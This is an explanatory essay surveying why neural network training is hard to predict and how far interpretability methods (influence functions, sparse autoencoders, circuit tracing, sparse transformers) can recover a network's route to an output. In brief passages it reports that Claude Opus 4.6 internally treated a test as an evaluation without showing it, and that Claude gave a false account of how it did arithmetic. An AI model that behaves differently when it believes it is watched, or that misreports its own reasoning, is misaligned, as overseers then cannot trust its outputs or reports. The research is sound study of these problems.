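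Training also involves feedback, because the gradient depends on all the weights, and each step uses the gradient to change the weights, which changes the gradient for the next step. In the worked training step for the exclusive-or network, the weights into h₁ fell by 0.05. If the output weight on h₂ had been −0.5 instead of −1, they would have fallen by 0.075, although nothing about h₁ itself would have been different. With billions of weights, nobody can solve for the whole course of training in advance, so researchers have to run experiments and generalize from them, at the risk of biased designs and results that others can't reproduce.

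Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. Researchers taught one network to sort shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving to irregular ones. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on when they switched. In another experiment, an invisible change to a single training image flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. An engineer could not have predicted this by looking through the training images.

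Stein and Raidl conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible, since a network without these features would no longer learn in the same way. *The Opacity of Descent*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further, arguing that training is essentially opaque. According to the paper, researchers can explain their choice of architectures and losses, but they can't foresee what kind of solution training will find, and they understand the learned features only afterwards.

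Neither argument shows that researchers can't find out how a trained network reaches its outputs. They could fail to foresee a solution and still work out how it operates afterwards, as they did with some of the very small networks. But both arguments are a problem for the view that knowing the training recipe is understanding enough, because in both the recipe is put to the same test that the trained weights failed.

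### What theories of training can predict

A system whose details are unpredictable can still be predictable on average. Nobody can guess the thousandth value of the logistic map at r = 4, but mathematicians can prove that, from nearly every starting point, about 20% of the values in a long run will be below 0.1. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope to find similar laws about totals and averages in networks. They regard a theory that follows individual parameters in practical networks as nearly hopeless.

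The most useful of these laws so far are *scaling laws*. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. For size, with the other two not holding the network back, the law looks like this:

loss ≈ a × (number of parameters)^(−α)

If a tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by 15%, the next tenfold increase should cut it by about 15% again. Engineers can therefore train small networks, fit a and α, and forecast the loss of a much larger one. But they have to measure α, because no theory can reliably predict it from the data and the architecture.

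Theorists have explained another regularity in more depth. It involves *sharpness*, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. Near the bottom of a valley with sharpness s, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and s = 19, the multiplier is −0.9, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. With s = 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and each overshoot is bigger than the last. The boundary between shrinking and growing overshoots is at s = 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

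By this calculation, training should fail if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In experiments on three architectures, with every step computed from all the training data, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it. Researchers call this the *edge of stability*. It happens because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Simon and colleagues report that newer equations built on this idea closely match the path of the weights. In *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, their co-author Jeremy Cohen (2026) still calls gradient descent the simplest optimizer that researchers don't yet understand in deep learning, then sets out to repair the traditional account. *The Opacity of Descent* cites the edge of stability as evidence that training is hard to predict, but the phenomenon is now one of the better-understood parts of training.

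Some quantities even stay nearly constant during training. For a unit like h₁ or h₂, one such quantity is the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the square of its outgoing weight. This quantity would never change if training moved in infinitely small steps. In the worked training step, it went from 1 to 0.9975 for h₁ and from 2 to 2.005 for h₂, although some parameters changed by 10%.

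| Regularity | What researchers can predict | What they can't yet explain or predict |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | The loss of a large network, from measurements on smaller ones | The exponents, from the data and architecture alone |
| Edge of stability | That sharpness settles near 2/η, and the path of the weights, when each step uses all the data | Why sharpness rises in the first place, and the general case where steps use random batches |
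| Learning rate and width | With the right scaling, the best learning rate for a wide network, from tests on a narrower one | Why this works so well at the widths engineers use |
| Learning rate and batch size | That doubling both and halving the number of steps leaves plain gradient descent on nearly the same path | Which optimizers will work best, and why |
| Last hidden layer of a classifier | That examples of each class end up clustered, with the clusters evenly spaced | Which properties of the inputs the earlier layers will use |

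Simon and colleagues mostly describe the accuracy of these predictions in words, such as "near-optimal" for learning rates carried over from narrower networks. They admit that theory still plays little role in everyday practice and engineers found most of their methods by trial and error. They respond to doubts that a theory will ever come by arguing that large networks became successful only recently and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

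Some evidence suggests that the result of training is less erratic than the path to it. Image generators with different architectures, trained on the same kind of pictures, can produce nearly identical images when they start from the same random noise. If different training setups often lead to almost the same learned function, much of the sensitivity that Stein and Raidl describe may not matter for the result. Nobody knows how widely this holds, and whether two networks' internal representations look alike depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

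These theories make the recipe view more attractive because they provide some of the foresight that Stein and Raidl thought was missing. They are much less help in understanding a particular output. A scaling law might forecast a language model's average loss very accurately without indicating which questions the model will get wrong. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of this kind will be too low-level to deal with meaning by itself, and leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's internal computations. There are also big gaps in what is known about training. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher in the field, argues that the fundamental laws of deep learning are already known, since people wrote them. Its author still doesn't know why networks do well on inputs that weren't in their training data.

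### Tracing an output back to training examples

If most of the information in a network came from its training data, one way to explain an output is to find the examples responsible for it. The obvious method is to remove an example, train the network again and see whether the output changes. But this would take a separate training run for every example, and a language model may be trained on billions of them.

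*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. The statistician's method is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter θ, trained to be as close as possible to the numbers 1, 2 and 6. With squared error, θ ends up at their average, 3. The estimated change from removing an example is

change in θ ≈ (1/n) × (slope of that example's loss) ÷ (curvature of the average loss)

With a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each number z, the slope for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that θ will fall by 1, to 2. The actual average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the estimate is fairly poor with three examples, but with a thousand it would be off by a tenth of a percent. The effect on a particular output is the change in θ multiplied by the slope of the loss on that output.

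In a network, the slopes become gradients and the curvature becomes a table with a row and a column for every parameter. With 100 million parameters, this table has 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a valley that curves upwards in every direction, which is rarely true of networks. The usual fixes change what the formula measures. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that practical influence functions can measure something meaningful other than the effect of removing an example and retraining.

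Most successors to influence functions are attempts to fix one of these problems. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes them, some approximate the curvature better, some track the weights through training instead of using only the final weights, and others retrain on many random subsets of the data and compare the results.

In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested three versions of influence functions in an unusually controlled experiment, reported in *Under the Influence*. They picked a pattern a language model might learn, such as that people say "the boy hurt himself" and not "the boy hurt herself". They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained the pattern. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they had good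 reason to think that the removed sentences mattered. For each question, they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores were among those they had removed.

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten from the removed sentences, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
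| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed collection of text | Up to 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

An ordinary keyword search, given the same contrasting pairs, found the sentences with "himself" and "herself" perfectly and tied with the best influence method on the question about girls, but it did worse on the rest. These numbers also come from a favourable setup, because the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the right answer than the wrong one. A person who wants to explain a real output may not know which answer is right.

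However, a sentence outside the removed set isn't necessarily a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences in one analysis mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. The method may have failed to find the sentences that taught the fact, or the model may have relied mostly on how often it had seen "Paris". The test can't fully separate these explanations. Some of the high scores were clearly an artefact of how the researchers normalized them, which favoured very short lines such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

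Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each only once, so larger models may behave differently. But there are other reasons for caution. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates for language models matched only weakly what happened when researchers removed examples or gave them more weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

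### Why the answer changes between training runs

Even a perfect method would give different answers for different training runs. The two-weight perceptron from Søgaard's argument shows this. It learned from the examples (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its total for the new input (−1, 2) depended on which example came first, so removing (1, 1) has a different effect for each order.

| Order of training | Total with both examples | Total without (1, 1) | Effect of (1, 1) |
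|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), then (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The example accounts for the whole positive total in one run and has no effect in the other. Large networks have random starting weights as well as a random order of training examples. *f-INE* (2025) found that the loss on individual test examples, and the influence scores based on it, varied a lot between runs.

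*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained network as one draw from all the networks that the same data could have produced, and examines how removing an example would change that whole range. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A method that measured only averages would have underestimated how much the second point mattered. The paper also shows that, after long enough training, influence functions approximate the method of following the weights through training, even if the loss has more than one valley, which may help explain why influence functions work as well as they do on networks that break their original assumptions.

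But an engineer with a puzzling output usually wants to know about the network that produced it, not about others that might have existed. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. It proposes fixing the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other random choice, so that only changes to the data can change the result. The question about the perceptron then has a definite answer for each order of the examples. For a large network, such an answer could show that the output would have been different without a certain document, but the engineer would still not know what the network does with the weights that the document helped to set.

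## The view that the route can be recovered by taking the network apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network to find out how its weights produce its outputs. They think that training produces mechanisms people can find and describe, even though nobody designed them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares this research to biology. Evolution follows simple principles but produces intricate organisms, so biologists study the organisms as well as the principles. Simon and colleagues also compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they want their own theory of training to become the physics of deep learning.

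*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes taking a network apart as a cycle. Researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess against the network's behaviour. If the test fails, they split the network differently or revise the guess, then try again. Ideally they end up with something like an outline of a program. Sawant and Krejčí add that the effort would be practically doomed if similar networks did not form similar circuits, because researchers would have to start again with each one. That seems too strong, since an analysis of one widely used network could be useful even if it applied to no other.

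The first results were encouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2014 researchers found edge detectors in the early layers of AlexNet and detectors for more complex patterns in later layers. Soon afterwards, others found units in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

### Why single units are poor parts to start from

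In language models, a typical unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so its activation alone doesn't show which of them is present. One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so not every concept can have its own unit.

Two units are enough to represent three concepts if their activations can be negative. Suppose the two activations are (1, 0) for rain, (−0.5, 0.87) for music and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. On a graph, these pairs point in three evenly spaced directions. To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that concept's pair, adds the results, and turns a negative total into zero.

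| Concepts in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for rain | Reading for music | Reading for law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain and music | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three concepts change the activation of unit 1, so a researcher watching only that unit would struggle to say what it was for. The readings are clear when the concepts appear one at a time. When rain and music appear together, both readings are weaker, but this does little harm if the two rarely coincide.

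Researchers therefore look for directions like these, which they call features. They don't know the concepts in advance, so they train a second network to copy the activations of the first. The second network has many more units, but its loss includes a penalty for having many of them active at once:

loss = Σ (activation − copy)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Researchers can train a second network to rebuild the original network's activations, with a penalty for using many of its own units. The best-known networks of this kind are *sparse autoencoders*. If the penalty is large enough, the second network rebuilds each set of activations from only a few units. Many of these units respond to one recognizable thing, such as a place or a type of word. Researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them most.

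Two groups argued in November 2026 that the original units are better parts than most researchers had assumed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that units are active in few contexts and can be described briefly, and that people can predict when they will be active. One unit responds mainly to Colorado but, rarely, to tornadoes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, draw on a companion study which found that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. They used single units to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

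The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in work by one of the Goodfire researchers behind the first paper. As the headline suggests, not all researchers have accepted the work. If it is correct, researchers may have been wrong to expect each unit to have one meaning, when it has a few.

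### How researchers test a proposed circuit

Researchers test an explanation by changing a part of the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. For example, a researcher might think that h₂ in the exclusive-or network subtracts two from the count. To test this, they could record h₂'s activation of 1 on the input (1, 1) and insert that value into a run on (0, 1). The output should fall from 1 to −1, and it does.

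The result of changing a unit can depend on how engineers change it. If they set h₂ to zero, the output for (0, 1) is still 1. Many researchers prefer to freeze a unit at its average activation. For h₂ that average is 0.25, which makes the output 0.5. The two methods therefore disagree about whether h₂ matters for this input.

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually switch off the rest of the network to see whether the circuit is enough for the task, and switch off the circuit to see whether the network can still do the task without it.

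### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the most complete analyses of a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again at 0 after 112, much as hours start again on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

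The network has roughly 227,000 parameters. It looks up a list of 128 numbers for each input. An attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, combines the lists, and 512 hidden units process the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each input into angles. For an input a and a whole number k, it computes

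cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

These are the coordinates of a point that has gone round a circle ka/113 times. Adding 113 to a takes the point round exactly k more times, back to where it was, which is why angles suit this kind of addition. To add two numbers, the network needs the point for a + b. It gets there with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
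sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention layer and the hidden units compute these approximately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains more simply that the network represents each number as a rotation and performs one rotation after the other.

To read off the answer, the network rotates back by each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

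For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But with only one value of k, some wrong answers come very close, so the network adds up the results for five values. This is how three possible answers to 100 + 50 would score if all five counted equally:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
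|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, 45 would score 0.998 and nearly tie with the right answer. The other values of k separate them.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several kinds of evidence. Activations throughout the network rise and fall at regular intervals as the inputs increase. The weights from the hidden units to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each k. When they used these patterns to read the hidden activations, the results closely matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a short formula that involves only one value of k.

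They then edited the network and measured its loss on pairs it had not trained on.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the hidden activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five values of k in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten patterns from the hidden activations | 5.27 |

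Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing without the ten patterns. Removing almost everything except those patterns slightly improves its performance, presumably because the rest is mostly noise.

The explanation also solved a puzzle about training. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on other pairs until it had gone through the data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on them then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers tracked the five values of k through training and found that the rotation method had been developing gradually since about the 1,400th pass. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the answers the network had memorized. The researchers still couldn't predict when such a jump would happen.

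This network has more than 500 times as many parameters as the one ARC could only partly explain, yet a few lines are enough to explain it. That counts against Søgaard's view that networks are opaque only because they are large.

It was a favourable case, though, because everybody knew in advance what function the network computed, and mathematicians have used sines and cosines for centuries. Without those concepts, the researchers would have been in the position Boge worries about. The account also leaves 79 hidden units without a close fit, so it might not satisfy ARC.

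*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures. This gives some support to the idea that different networks form similar circuits, but the task may simply have few good solutions.

### Tracing one output of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model performs many tasks, and researchers have no known method to look for inside it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique developed at Anthropic for such models. The technique produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from a prompt to one output token.

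Researchers first trained a large set of features to substitute for the model's ordinary hidden units. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token. Replacing the hidden units with these features gives a *replacement model*, which is easier to interpret but less accurate than the original.

For each prompt, they then add error terms that make up the difference between the two models. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the values from the original model. After that, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

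effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between them

A feature's input is the sum of these effects, so the researchers can work backwards from the output to whatever contributed most. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. They usually cut the nodes to about a tenth, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and then label and group the remaining features by hand.

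For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the path through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

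When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two main paths in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues show a more detailed version, in which two paths with different precision produce the estimate.

The last-digit path included features for particular pairs of digits, such as "6 plus 9". The model needs an intermediate step like this because one feature can't recognize a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature meant to detect a sum of 5 were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined value as its totals for the first two pairs, so at least one of these new pairs must also pass the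 threshold, although neither sums to 5.

Interventions mostly supported the two-path account. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 one would expect if both ended in 6.

The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text with no obvious connection to sums. In one case, the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers substituted a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

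Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph for this conversation showed the same parallel paths as before, not the school method. They point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process. A model's own account of its route can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right.

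### How often the tracing worked

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they say the one-quarter figure is hard to estimate precisely.

Some of the gaps come from the replacement model. In a test on a smaller language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for only half the prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. The first graphs also showed what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added an explanation of attention patterns four months later.

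Lindsey and colleagues write that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about summarizing a trained network, though the Dallas example suggests that some individual outputs have fairly short explanations.

### Networks trained to be easy to take apart

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to keep the network from spreading each concept over many units during training. At every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They increased the number of zeros as training went on, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. This left each unit with few connections, which makes it harder for a concept to spread.

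The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at or above a set level. The circuits that remained were about one sixteenth the size of circuits from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One hidden unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, part of the attention mechanism uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. That value determines which mark comes next.

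Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It tracks nesting by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, so the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than one bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and in the experiment it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. By predicting the failure from the circuit, the researchers came close to passing Feynman's test.

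Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If the total number of parameters stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the predictions worse. Larger sparse models are both more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

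They also worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

To learn about ordinary models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose a single quotation mark. The researchers call these results preliminary.

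*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### How much researchers can recover from current models

The main 2026 results on Anthropic's more capable models show much more about what the activations contain at some point in the computation than about how the model got there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. If the description leaves out too much, the second copy can't rebuild the activation well.

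Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the situation as an evaluation, although its written output didn't indicate this. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and these can be false, so the researchers checked the findings with other methods.

The *Jacobian lens* is another way to list the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It uses the average effect, over many pieces of text, that small changes in the activations have on what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that leaves out the noisiest data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. On the Dallas prompt, a good lens would show "Texas". A researcher would still have to find out what had activated that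 concept and whether the answer depended on it.

A paper from July 2026 suggests that such methods might miss a lot. According to Anthropic's one-line summary, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems this way much better than its predecessors. Lindsey presents the shift as a change of priorities, not as a finding that full explanations are impossible.

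The estimate of a quarter of prompts is still the closest thing to an overall success rate, but it applies to a small model from 2024, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for any of the most capable models of 2026. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if they learned something worthwhile about it, so the share of behaviour explained must be much lower than a quarter. In their blog post about the 2025 papers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, they wrote that they don't understand how models do most of what they do.

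Most of these explanations also cover only one token, though in some cases the researchers could follow a process across several. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the final word, "rabbit", were active before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. But the researchers found planned words like this in only about half the poems they examined.

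Lindsey and colleagues say that a practised researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes. At ten minutes per token, analysing a 500-token reply would take more than 80 hours, even if the method worked every time. Someone would then have to connect the 500 explanations to explain the whole reply.

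## Whether a recovered explanation is the network's actual route

An explanation can correctly predict every output of a network and still describe the wrong steps. "The output is 1 when the inputs differ" is true of the exclusive-or network, but no unit in that network compares the inputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network. Researchers usually check this by changing activations and watching the output. How much these checks can show matters because partial or incorrect explanations can create false confidence, which Barez and colleagues count among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

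### Many explanations can pass the same check

Suppose one person reads h₁ in the exclusive-or network as a count of the inputs that are on. Another reads it as a yes-or-no signal that at least one input is on, and describes the whole network as "at least one, but not both". A researcher could compare the two accounts by recording h₁ on the input (1, 1), where it is 2, and inserting that value into a run on (0, 1). Under the first account, the output should be 2 because the count has gone up. Under the second, it should stay at 1 because at least one input is on in both runs. The output is 2, which matches the first account and not the second.

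But many checks test only which answer the network gives. If any output above one half means "yes", the second account passes too, because it gives the right answer for all six combinations of h₁ and h₂ that swapping activations between inputs can produce.

| h₁, h₂ | Output | Network's answer | "At least one, but not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
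| 0, 1 | −2 | No | No |
| 1, 1 | −1 | No | No |
| 2, 1 | 0 | No | No |

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, systematically searched for competing explanations of a network small enough to test every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and was trained to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations that treated every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and fitted the units' activations. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one network, not counting those in which several units together act as one gate.

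They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could carry out its steps. There are many ways to compute exclusive-or. For example, a network could check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tried two algorithms, and both had matches to the network's units that passed every swap, 159 in total.

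When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of units per layer from two to five, the median number of ways to read a network as logic gates rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four functions. Large language models are very different from these networks, so they might have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

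Some of these explanations may be true together. A network can do the same job twice in different units, so two circuits could each be enough on their own. Two readings of the same unit are harder to accept together, because they imply different results from changing it.

Gauderis and colleagues would choose the most concise of the explanations that are faithful enough. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this will help much. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject a completely different account because it uses one more unit. Gauderis and colleagues admit that what counts as concise also depends partly on what the reader already knows.

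Another response is to stop asking for a single explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Engineers who can predict and control a network using one explanation may not care whether another would work as well. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the more ambitious argument that networks contain implicit explanations researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. Even if they are right, two explanations could fit equally well.

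### Matching any network to any algorithm

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers must translate the network's activations into the algorithm's steps. For h₂ this is easy, because 1 means "both" and 0 means "not both". In larger networks the information is usually spread over many units, so researchers train a translation and normally restrict it to linear formulas.

The definition of a match doesn't require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without it, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, that changing a layer's activations can produce any output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's steps.

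A result like this holds because, if every input produces different activations, a complicated enough translation can recover the input from them, run the algorithm on it, and label the activations with the results. The algorithm is then part of the translation rather than the network.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small language models with public weights, and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". They tested whether the models matched an algorithm that first works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models, which had random weights and could not do the task.

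One response is to keep the translation linear. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear translations came close to a perfect match only after training, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task, as one would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. But the translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear translation can perform part of the computation. Other researchers have also found that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear translation could miss it.

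Another safeguard is to test the translation on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible translation did badly. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. A match that holds for new names, sentence patterns and topics is therefore much better evidence than a match on familiar ones.

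### Plausible features from untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied them to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies of these models with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. When the researchers replaced the input with random noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

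This result may come from the text itself, because most words are rare and even a random network can pass on information about which word it received. A feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe, but it doesn't help anyone understand what training produced. Heap and colleagues found signs that the trained models contained more than such features, though the scores didn't reflect the difference. In later layers, the trained models' features responded less to single words, while the random models' features remained tied to them.

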